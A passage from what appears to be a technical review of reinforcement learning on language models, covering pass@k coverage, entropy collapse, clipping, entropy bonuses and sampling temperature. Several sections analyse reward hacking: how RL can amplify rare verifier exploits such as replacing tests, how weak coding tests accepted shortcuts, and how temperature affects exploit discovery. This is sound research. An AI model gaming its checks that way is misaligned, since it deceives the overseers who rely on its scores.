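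The balance depended heavily on the task. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside math, and on three kinds of puzzle the earlier model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-coloring task, the earlier model solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the earlier model solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, at 40% to 30%.

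These models also show that coverage can shrink without entropy collapse. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats during the prolonged training, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, partly because more of the answers were correct.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, provides better evidence of expansion. It trained a distilled 7B model with RL on math and code. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, the trained model's pass@k was about 10 points higher than the starting model's at every k from 1 to 1,024. The trained model also solved 23 problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, and 30 such problems on an earlier version of the benchmark.

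Wu and colleagues retested this model too, and counted 28 gains and 56 losses. Both results can be right, because that count pools coding with math, factual questions and puzzles. RL on coding problems may well extend what a model can do in coding while it loses some ability elsewhere.

Imitation seems to expand coverage more reliably than RL. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. On Minerva, pass@256 rose from 63.2% to 66.9% with fine-tuning and fell to 55.2% with DAPO, although DAPO had the better pass@1. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model had higher pass@k than its base model at every k measured. Worked solutions can contain methods that a model would hardly ever sample itself.

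### Evolution strategies and GRPO

The loss of coverage might also come from the way GRPO explores. Ba and colleagues compared it with an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the weights of several copies of the model, scores the responses from each copy, and moves the original weights towards the noise that earned above-average rewards:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

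Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $z_i$ is that copy's standardized reward and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Variety among the copies helps find a correct response. If one copy succeeds 50% of the time and another 10%, one response from each has a 55% chance of including a correct one. Two responses from a single model that succeeds 30% of the time have a 51% chance. Training ends with a single model, though, and Ba and colleagues prove only that this model can keep the advantage under certain conditions.

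In their experiments, which gave both methods the same amount of computation, GRPO usually gained more at one attempt and the evolution strategy did better at 32. Each cell gives average pass@1 and pass@32:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
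| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Ba and colleagues trained the first three models on GSM8K and tested them on six benchmarks. GRPO lowered both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Five of the six benchmarks cover other kinds of task, so some of this loss may be ordinary forgetting. But pass@32 also fell on GSM8K itself for all three models.

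They trained the last model on harder math problems, and GRPO slightly raised its average pass@32 across four math benchmarks. This result and the small early losses in Yue and colleagues' run suggest that narrowing depends on how much the model still has to learn from its training problems. GSM8K is easy for these models (the 7B model started at 91.8%), so further training on it may mostly reinforce what they already do.

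### Lucky guesses and weak tests

Pass@k counts every accepted response as a success, including lucky guesses. These are a minor problem at one attempt but a serious one at a thousand. Answers to AIME problems are integers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct answer is 64% with 1,024 such guesses and over 99.9% with 8,192. Real models don't guess uniformly, and Wu and colleagues' starting model still missed two of the 30 AIME24 problems after 8,192 attempts. But a model with more varied wrong answers will solve more problems by luck, which favors the base model at large k.

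To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, after they removed the problems that were easiest to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's coverage, but these samples are small.

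Pass@32 is a worse measure on multiple-choice questions. GPQA, a science test in Ba and colleagues' comparison, has four options per question, so 32 random guesses will almost always include the right one. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 21.4% with one attempt, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 94.4% with 32. A higher pass@32 on this test mostly means that the model spreads its guesses more widely. Without GPQA and CSQA, the other multiple-choice benchmark, the evolution strategy still has the highest average pass@32 for all three models, and GRPO still has the lowest.

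Coding problems are harder to pass by guessing, and Yue and colleagues consider pass@k reliable for them, but this depends on the tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that some of the training problems used for DeepCoder, another open coding model, have tests that accept incorrect programs. With such tests, pass@k measures how often a model gets past the verifier, whether by solving the problem or by exploiting a gap. Wu and colleagues also warn that even infrequent false acceptances can affect their counts at large k. A rise in pass@k is therefore evidence of new ability only if someone has checked the newly accepted responses.

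The same kind of sampling can help find exploits, but finding none is weak reassurance. If none of 1,024 responses contains an exploit, the true exploit rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a training run with 256 rollouts per step would sample at least one exploit in about half of its steps. Evaluation settings can also hide exploits. Yue and colleagues evaluated at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens, but sampled at temperature 1.0 in their own training runs.

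### What reweighting does to a rare exploit

If RL mostly changes the probabilities of responses the model can already produce, then whether a rare exploit becomes more or less likely depends on which other responses the verifier accepts for the same problem.

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and uses an exploit that the verifier always accepts 0.05% of the time. The simplest kind of reweighting raises both rates in proportion, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1. When 95% of responses pass, 0.94% of all responses use the exploit, about 19 times the original rate.

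The plain policy gradient puts rare responses at a greater disadvantage, because it changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability. If we treat the correct solution, the exploit and failure as three choices, the exploit's probability rises to just over 0.1% and then declines. It is back to 0.05% when 95% of responses pass, and falls to 0.02% at 99%. The model loses the exploit the same way it loses a rare correct method, even though the verifier never rejects the exploit.

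If we swap the two starting rates, as could happen on a problem that is too hard for the model, the exploit replaces the correct solution. With the rates swapped, the first response to earn a reward has about a 99% chance of being the exploit, compared with about 1% in the original case.

Real models share their weights across problems, so an exploit that becomes more common on hard problems could spread to easier ones. This matters most for general tricks, such as replacing the tests, because training reinforces the same trick on every problem where it works, while a correct solution may help with only a few problems.

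*AceReason-Nemotron* describes a training run that included coding problems with weak tests. Midway through the run, accuracy on the well-tested evaluation problems dropped suddenly. The developers suspect that the model had learned to ignore edge cases or write slow brute-force programs, which the weak tests accepted. They didn't measure how common those shortcuts were before training, so it's unclear from this run whether RL amplified habits the model already had or found new ones.

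## How do clip-higher and entropy regularization keep entropy from collapsing?

Engineers mostly counter entropy collapse by letting training raise the probability of rare tokens faster (clip-higher) or by adding a term to the objective that rewards uncertainty (entropy regularization). Both can preserve entropy, but the effects vary between models and datasets, and higher entropy often brings little or no gain in test scores.

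### Raising the upper clipping limit

In *DAPO* (2025), Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues introduced clip-higher after entropy collapsed in their early GRPO runs. They kept the lower clipping limit at 0.2 and raised the upper one from 0.2 to 0.28. A token that starts at a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2% on one batch of rollouts, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% under either limit.

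An extra 0.08 percentage points sounds trivial, but it compounds, because the next batch comes from the updated model and starts from the higher probability. At the fastest rate the limits allow, a token needs 22 batches to climb from 1% to 50% with an upper limit of 0.2, and 16 with 0.28. (These numbers are approximate. A token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes the limit, but a large step can overshoot, and updates to other tokens can carry its probability further.)

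The measurements in *DAPO* fit this account, since tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

Clip-higher's direct gain in score was modest. The developers started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 30% on AIME 2024, and added their techniques one at a time. Ignoring responses that ran past the length limit raised the score to 36%, and clip-higher raised it to 38%. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong. On a test of 30 problems, clip-higher's two points amount to about 0.6 of a problem. The order of the additions also affects how much each one appears to contribute, and clip-higher may have made the later techniques more effective.

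Jin and colleagues varied the two limits separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. Their results show how weakly entropy and scores are connected. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks:

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Entropy (nats per token) | Score with one attempt | Score with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
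| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| none | none | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Clip-higher kept entropy about 30 times as high as the default clipping limits did. It lowered the score by one point with a single attempt and raised it by 2.5 points with 64 attempts. Tightening the lower limit also preserved some entropy, but it lowered both scores.

Clip-higher also has no target level of entropy. In this experiment, entropy ended well above the model's starting level of about 0.37 nats, and Xu and colleagues saw it oscillate noticeably. Too much entropy is also harmful. *DAPO* associates it with gibberish and repetition, and reports the best results when entropy rose slowly.

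### Why clipping has no effect in on-policy training

Strictly on-policy training updates the model only once on each batch of fresh rollouts. Every probability ratio is then 1, so raising the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28, or any higher value, has no effect. Xu and colleagues therefore consider clip-higher incompatible with this kind of training. *DAPO* used 16 updates per batch, so the ratios could move away from 1 after the first update.

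Training with one update per batch isn't always strictly on-policy, though. *Magistral* (2025), by Abhinav Rastogi, Albert Jiang and colleagues, describes how Mistral AI trained its first reasoning models. Mistral's system keeps generating responses during training and replaces the model's weights partway through a response. The weights may have changed several times by the time a response reaches the trainer, so the ratios can differ from 1 even with one update per batch.

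Clip-higher could therefore work in Mistral's system, where the developers adjusted its upper limit by hand. They moved the limit between 0.26 and 0.28 to keep entropy stable while training Magistral Medium. For Magistral Small they chose 0.3, because supervised fine-tuning had left that model with far lower entropy. Telling the model in the prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want" also raised its entropy.

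### Adding an entropy bonus

Entropy regularization changes the objective itself:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy entropy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus doesn't depend on clipping, it also works with a single update per batch.

A simplified case shows why $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Suppose the model makes one choice, and token $j$ leads to an expected reward of $r_j$. The distribution that maximizes expected reward plus the bonus is

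$$p_j \propto \exp(r_j/\alpha)$$

Now suppose one token leads to a correct answer five percentage points more often than each of 150,000 others. With $\alpha = 0.0025$, the best distribution gives that token a probability of 99.97%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the token's probability is only 0.1%, because the other tokens together outweigh it by about 1,000 to 1, even though each is less than 1% as likely.

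Real training stops well short of this optimum, and many wrong tokens would lose more than five points. But the example shows that a fourfold change in the coefficient can make a near-certain choice nearly random, and that the right coefficient depends on how much each choice affects the reward, which differs between datasets.

Mistral ran into this problem when training a 3-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus. On math problems, entropy fell despite the bonus, but on a mixture of math and code, entropy exploded with the same coefficient. Clip-higher worked better in both cases, keeping entropy up on math and letting it decrease on the mixture, so Mistral dropped the bonus and relied on the upper clipping limit instead. *Magistral* doesn't explain why the results differed between the two datasets, but the simplified case suggests that the balance between reward and bonus may have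 changed.

Xu and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy regularization coefficient of 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and responses became much longer. The best checkpoint still averaged 47.8% on six math benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for plain GRPO.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an entropy bonus with a coefficient five times smaller did far more harm. With one update per batch, the bonus cut the average math score of Qwen2.5-32B from 48.6% to 23.3%, and that of Qwen3-14B from 57.4% to 50.4%. It also made the models more often sample words that didn't fit the context, such as "cost" and "fine". At some positions where the model wrote "wait", the entropy was above 10 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among more than 22,000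 tokens.

#### Adjusting the coefficient during training

A natural remedy is to let the coefficient respond to entropy. Jin and colleagues did this when they held entropy near its starting level, using a rule that He and colleagues had proposed:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\qquad
c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + s & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k < \delta \\ c_k - s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

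At step $k$, the entropy bonus applies only if entropy is below the target $\delta$. The stored coefficient $c_k$ grows by a fixed amount $s$ after each step below the target and shrinks by the same amount otherwise. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target.

The choice of target still affected the scores. With a target of 0.366 nats, the model's entropy before training, the average score was 45.4% with one attempt and 73.8% with 64. With a target of 0.2 nats, the scores were 43.1% and 72.1%. Plain GRPO scored 45.0% and 71.3%, so the higher target scored slightly higher on both measures, while the lower target scored about two points lower with one attempt.

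Jin and colleagues also controlled entropy without a bonus. They gave tokens with positive advantages a weight between 0 and 1, lowering it by 0.05 whenever entropy was below the target of 0.2 nats and raising it by 0.05 otherwise. Entropy settled near the target, and the scores were 45.7% and 73.2%. The method follows from their finding that positive advantages drive the collapse. Entropy reached 0.88 nats when they removed positive advantages and fell to 0.015 when they removed negative ones. Removing either kind lowered the single-attempt score by more than two points.

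#### Staying close to a reference model

GRPO's original objective already included a term that can help preserve entropy, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a reference model. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the reference model's outputs are still varied, the penalty discourages the trained model from becoming deterministic.

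In the same single-choice case, with a penalty weight of $\beta$ and a reference probability of $p^{\text{ref}}_j$, the best distribution is

$$p_j \propto p^{\text{ref}}_j\exp(r_j/\beta)$$

Irrelevant tokens that were rare in the reference model therefore stay rare, which avoids the main danger of an entropy bonus, but useful rare tokens may stay rare too. With *DeepSeekMath*'s KL weight of 0.04, a token that starts at 1% and raises the success rate by five percentage points over the alternatives can rise only to about 3.4%. A token that turns certain failure into certain success would still rise to nearly 100%.

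Many recent recipes omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* reports that the penalty mainly hindered training and didn't justify the extra computation for a reference model. Its developers tried using a running average of the model's recent weights as the reference, but found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit by hand. Neither paper gives scores with and without the penalty, so we can't tell from these papers how large its effect is.

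### Targeting particular tokens

An entropy bonus applies at every token, but a small share of tokens can account for much of the change in entropy. Several methods therefore intervene only on selected tokens.

#### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on the basis of their covariance analysis. Both methods give each token in a batch a score:

$$\text{score} = (\log p - \overline{\log p})\,(A - \bar{A})$$

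The bars indicate averages over the batch. Tokens with high positive scores tend to lower entropy the most. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them in but penalizes changes to the model's distribution at those positions.

The highest scores probably belong to rare tokens in rejected responses. Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.25 and the average advantage is zero. A nearly certain token is only 0.25 above the average log-probability, so even with an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, it scores about 0.66. A token with a probability of 0.1% is 6.66 below the average, so with an advantage of −1 it scores 6.66. Common tokens could hardly reach the average of 5.654 that Cui and colleagues measured for the top 0.02%. The two methods may therefore work partly by limiting how much training lowers the probability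 of rare tokens in rejected responses.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Cov kept entropy at 0.209 nats and scored 45.0% with one attempt and 75.8% with 64. KL-Cov kept it at 0.197 nats and scored 43.5% and 74.4%. Leaving out a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages scored 44.9% and 73.1%. Clip-Cov, which chooses tokens by covariance, scored almost the same as this random selection with one attempt but higher with 64.

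#### Protecting rare tokens

Another selective method, 80/20, updates the model only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model is uncertain regardless of which token it samples. Huang and colleagues argue that the probability of the sampled token better indicates which tokens need protection. Early in training, the least likely tokens often included words that change the direction of an argument, such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps", while high-entropy positions more often produced mathematical terms and formatting.

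Their method, Lp-Reg, protects unlikely tokens that the model still considers plausible. At each position, it discards every token whose probability is less than 2% of the most likely token's, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then penalizes the model for moving away from this filtered distribution. The penalty applies only if the sampled token meets three conditions:

- Its probability is among the lowest in the batch (the lowest 1% for Qwen3-14B and 0.5% for Qwen2.5-32B).
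- It survives the filter.
- It has a negative advantage.

Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90%, another has 5%, "wait" has 3%, and thousands of others share the remaining 2%. If each of the others is below the 1.8% cut-off, the filter removes them, and "wait" gets 3.06% in the filtered distribution. The penalty is $\sum_j q_j \log(q_j/p_j)$, where $q$ is the filtered distribution and $p$ is the model's own. While "wait" stays at 3%, its term in the sum is about 0.0006. If its probability fell to 0.03% while the filtered distribution stayed the same, the term would be about 0.14. But the method recomputes the filtered distribution as the model changes, so the penalty stops protecting "wait" if its probability drops below the cut-off.

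Without the filter, Huang and colleagues saw entropy explode and performance collapse. When they applied the penalty to the highest-entropy tokens instead of the least likely ones, entropy spiked and then collapsed. A cut-off helps because meaningful words had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones throughout training, although they acknowledge that it can't separate the two perfectly.

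With one update per batch, Lp-Reg raised the average math score from 57.4% to 60.2% on Qwen3-14B and from 48.6% to 52.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. The 32B model trained stably with Lp-Reg for about 3,000 steps. The other methods' 32B runs lasted at most about 800 steps, so it isn't clear which of them would also have stayed stable that long.

#### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues turned their entropy-flow totals into a method for strictly on-policy training, called OPEFO. With $U$ for the total increase in entropy and $D$ for the size of the total decrease, it calculates

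$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

It then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$. If $D$ is three times $U$, then $\lambda$ is 0.5. The increase grows from $U$ to $1.5U$ and the decrease shrinks from $3U$ to $1.5U$, so the two cancel.

OPEFO kept entropy stable on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and scored 52.4%, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with one update per batch. During training, $\lambda$ averaged only 0.001, so most corrections must have been small. However, fixing $\lambda$ at 0.001 lowered the score to 49.8%, which suggests that the timing of the corrections matters.

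### How much do these methods improve scores?

The table below compares several of the methods with GRPO using multiple updates per batch. Each number is the change in average math score, in percentage points. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch, and Xu and colleagues trained the same model with eight. Huang and colleagues trained the two larger models, also with eight.

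| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4 updates | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8 updates | Qwen2.5-32B, 8 updates | Qwen3-14B, 8 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | −1.0 | +4.3 | +4.2 | +5.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.0 | +5.2 | – | – |
| KL-Cov | −1.5 | +5.0 | +2.7 | +6.2 |
| 80/20 | – | – | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| Lp-Reg | – | – | +3.3 | +6.0 |
| Plain GRPO with 1 update | −0.9 | +4.6 | +1.3 | +6.3 |

The last row shows that making one update per batch improved scores about as much as the specialized methods did in every column except Qwen2.5-32B. Much of the specialized methods' apparent benefit may therefore come from repairing damage caused by reusing old rollouts. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, entropy also collapsed with one update, so the better score didn't depend on keeping entropy high.

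The two experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave conflicting results on whether these methods help. They used different benchmarks and training settings, and Xu et al. gave the single-update run a higher learning rate. Xu et al. and Huang et al. also report the best result from each run, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate.

Higher entropy doesn't guarantee that a model solves more problems over many attempts, either. In the results of Xu and colleagues, plain GRPO averaged 71.1% on four benchmarks with 32 attempts, clip-higher 70.7%, and Clip-Cov and KL-Cov 72.4% each. The entropy bonus scored only 66.6%, despite producing the highest entropy late in training. The extra variety must have consisted largely of wrong answers. (Xu and colleagues tested with top-p 0.7, so some of the variety these methods preserved may not have shown up.)

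### Gains from random rewards and lower entropy

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that models benefit from higher entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites work by Agarwal and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, who trained models directly to lower their entropy and reported substantial gains without a verifier. It also discusses experiments with random rewards, in which a coin flip decides whether to accept each response. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that training on random rewards greatly improved the MATH500 scores of Qwen-Math models.

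Random rewards don't depend on the response, so their updates should average to zero. One explanation for the gains from training on them is that clipping biases the updates. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 percentage points per batch, while a token at 80% can gain 16. Training might then reinforce the responses the model already tends to give, including memorized answers. Other researchers found signs that Qwen-Math's training data included MATH500 problems. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes made models worse.

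*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes much of this explanation. It derives bounds on the bias from clipping and concludes that this bias provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping does lower entropy when rewards are random, but lower entropy alone wasn't enough to improve performance, and the paper rejects a direct causal link between the two. Random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, so contamination of Qwen-Math can't be the whole explanation. The paper proposes instead that the gains depend on how random rewards disagree with the correctness of responses.

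Lower entropy can also raise a single-attempt score by making a model favor its most common answer. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On a second question, it is correct 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average score is 45%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets the first question right and the second wrong, and the average rises to 50%. However, pass@k falls because the model now never solves the second question.

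The random-reward and low-entropy results are therefore good evidence against using entropy as a stand-in for performance, but they don't show that losing rare responses is harmless to a model.

### Rare solutions and rare exploits

None of these methods uses information about what a rare token leads to. "Wait" could begin the correction of an algebra mistake, or a plan to write a test function that checks nothing. An entropy bonus makes both continuations more likely before the verifier has accepted either. If both fail, Lp-Reg can protect the word in both cases. If both succeed, clip-higher raises the limit on how much the word's probability can increase, equally in both cases.

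## What does sampling temperature change during training?

Sampling temperature changes which rollouts a run collects, unlike clip-higher or an entropy bonus. Training on rollouts sampled at a higher temperature therefore makes a model's outputs more or less varied only through which of those rollouts pass the verifier.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, compared heating the rollouts with changing the model itself. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO until entropy had fallen below 0.08 nats. From there, one run simply raised the rollout temperature to 1.2. Another first trained the model to imitate its own output distribution at temperature 1.2, which brought entropy above 0.12 nats, and then continued RL as before. The table gives average scores on five math benchmarks, with one attempt and with eight:

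| Method | 4B, one attempt | 4B, eight attempts | 8B, one attempt | 8B, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| DAPO with an entropy bonus | 29.9% | 44.0% | 35.4% | 49.8% |
| Hotter rollouts | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| Reheated model | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

Reheating the model and sampling rollouts at a higher temperature both beat plain DAPO, but the evidence that reheating works better is thin. Reheating's lead of 2.1 points with eight attempts on the 8B model comes almost entirely from three extra AIME problems. Yang and colleagues suggest that hotter rollouts may be less effective because they come from a different distribution than the one being trained.

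### Sampling at one temperature and training at another

A sampler at temperature $T$ draws token $j$ with probability $q_j$ proportional to $p_j^{1/T}$, where $p_j$ is the token's probability at temperature 1. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the sampler's probability for a response matches the model's own only at $T=1$. If the trainer calculates probabilities at temperature 1 but the rollouts were sampled at temperature 1.2, unlikely tokens count too heavily in the update.

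Importance weights correct this by multiplying each token's contribution by $w_j = p_j/q_j$. Suppose one token has a probability of 1% and another has the remaining 99%. At temperature 1.2 the sampler draws the rare token 2.1% of the time, and its weight is 0.47, so on average it counts for 1% again. Weighting therefore reduces how much the model learns from each draw of the rare token, but the run still draws it about twice as often as it would at temperature 1.

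Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, notes that importance weights also don't correct the advantages, which still depend on the responses the sampler drew for the group. Large weights make training noisy, so implementations usually cap them, which leaves the correction incomplete. At temperature 0.8, the sampler draws the same rare token only 0.32% of the time, so its weight is 3.1. Under Pan's cap of 2, the token counts for 0.64% instead of the full 1%.

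Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let It Calm* that importance weights add the least variance at temperature 1, and add more as the temperature moves away from 1 in either direction. This extra variance builds up quickly over a response. Over 300 independent 99/1 choices, the average squared weight of the whole response is 1 at temperature 1, about 6 at 1.2 and about 77 at 0.8. Weighting each token separately avoids multiplying the weights together but is only an approximation. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes another option, which uses a single ratio for the whole response to decide whether to apply its update. The paper estimates that adding such corrections to GRPO increases computation by about 25%, because the trainer has to recalculate the old model's probabilities.

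Engineers can avoid the mismatch by using the sampling temperature in the trainer too. The training framework verl does this by default, and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the sampling temperature into both the numerator and denominator of GRPO's probability ratio. Training then improves the model as it behaves at that temperature. If a model learns to choose the right token 99.9% of the time at temperature 1.2, it chooses that token 99.97% of the time at temperature 1. Training on rollouts sampled at a high temperature could therefore make the model's distribution at temperature 1 sharper.

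In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared matched and unmatched temperatures when the temperature varied from token to token. Matching them gave better scores and steadier training, especially early on, when the gradients were large.

A logging default can also make the correction wrong. The generation engine vLLM normally records each token's probability before applying the temperature, but importance weights should be computed from the probabilities the sampler actually used. Pan had to change the setting to record those.

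### Training at a fixed temperature

Low temperatures did badly in most of the experiments that trained on fresh or nearly fresh rollouts. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared 0.6 with 1.0, using groups of 16 rollouts. At 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell close to zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed, then stalled. At 1.0, entropy still declined eventually, but the model learned more early in training. *Scaling Up RL* likewise found training unstable early on at 0.6 and more stable at 1.2.

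*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found the same trade-off in coding when it trained an 8B model at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Lower temperatures gave steadier entropy but worse coding scores, while higher ones risked an entropy explosion.

Zhuang and colleagues found smaller differences between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 when they trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model with DAPO. The average score on four math benchmarks was 23.1% at 1.0 and 24.6% at 1.2. With 256 attempts, the run at 1.2 scored 2.6 points higher on AIME24 and 1.6 points higher on AIME25, a difference of less than one problem on each.

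No single temperature suits every model, because some models are much more certain than others. Li and colleagues report that a temperature of 0.6 can make training fail, while Qwen3 models trained stably even at 1.8. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, setting the temperature to keep entropy, calculated after applying the temperature, at around 0.3 nats.

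Entropy figures from runs at different temperatures are hard to compare, even when researchers calculate all of them at temperature 1. In the first five steps of Pan's 1.5B runs, when the model had barely changed, its entropy was 0.28 to 0.30 nats on rollouts sampled at 0.8 and 0.74 to 0.96 nats on rollouts sampled at 1.0. Sampling at a higher temperature produces more unusual text, and the model's predictions of what comes next are less certain in those contexts. A higher entropy curve may therefore partly reflect the sampled text rather than a change in the model.

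Temperature may also matter less as training goes on. Li and colleagues measured the share of distinct four-token sequences across eight responses to the same problem. Runs at higher temperatures started with more variety, but runs at different temperatures converged to similar levels. If this holds in general, temperature should affect the discovery of exploits mostly early in a run.

### When the sampler falls behind

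Large training systems often generate rollouts with an outdated copy of the model because refreshing that copy takes time. Pan tested how temperature interacts with this delay by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K and refreshing the copy only every 192 steps. The trainer used temperature 1 and capped importance weights throughout.

With the sampler also at temperature 1, all three runs reached at least 80% accuracy, collapsed at around step 190, and finished at 61%, 59% and 47%. With the sampler at 0.8, three runs finished at 85% to 86%. Pan's explanation is that a cooler sampler mostly draws tokens the trained model already favors, and the two copies' probabilities for these tokens drift apart more slowly. At step 110, the KL divergence between the copies was 0.05 to 0.06 nats per token in the runs at 0.8 and 0.12 to 0.13 in the runs at 1.

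Pan then used two 7B runs to predict that a refresh interval of 144 steps would be too long at temperature 1 but not at 0.8. On both seeds tested, the run at temperature 1 degraded before its first refresh and the run at 0.8 did not, although one of the 0.8 runs faltered temporarily later.

Lowering the sampling temperature helped only under some conditions. When Pan refreshed the sampler every 96 steps, runs at both temperatures ended at about 86%. Going down to 0.6 brought no further benefit, and lowering the temperature without importance weights led to collapse on all three seeds.

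These results are compatible with the finding that low temperatures destabilize training, because the experiments measure different risks. Low temperatures produce too little variety in fresh rollouts, while high temperatures leave stale rollouts with too many tokens whose probabilities have since changed. Pan's evidence covers one model family and two math datasets, so the best temperature of about 0.8 probably won't apply elsewhere. Lowering the temperature for stability also reduces discovery, since a choice with a 1% probability at temperature 1.0 has a 0.32% probability at 0.8.

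### Changing the temperature within a response

*Let It Calm* proposes starting each response hot and cooling it as the response continues, on the grounds that early tokens set the direction and later ones fill in details. The temperature at token $t$ is

$$T_t = \max\big(1 + T_{\max} - e^{t/d},\ T_{\min}\big)$$

The starting temperature $T_{\max}$ is 1.2, and the minimum $T_{\min}$ is 0.1 for the smaller models and 0.8 for the 7B model. The constant $d$ starts at 25 and grows by 5 each training step, so the cooling takes longer as responses lengthen. A short opening of template words stays at temperature 1.

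These settings lower the temperature far more than they raise it. If token counting starts after the template words, the temperature at the beginning of training falls below 1 after about 5 tokens and reaches 0.1 after 19. By step 100, it falls below 1 after 96 tokens and reaches 0.1 after 390. Most of a long response is therefore sampled almost deterministically.

Yang, Yang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The schedule gave higher pass@16 on all three models. On a stricter measure, the worst of 16 responses, the smaller models kept their gains only with importance weights. The advantage over fixed temperatures also shrank when the group size increased to 16.

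This schedule makes an exploit more likely if the model can choose it in its opening words. It makes an exploit that needs an unlikely choice later on almost impossible, because an option with a 1% probability at temperature 1 has a probability of about $10^{-20}$ at temperature 0.1.

### Different temperatures for different tokens and rollouts

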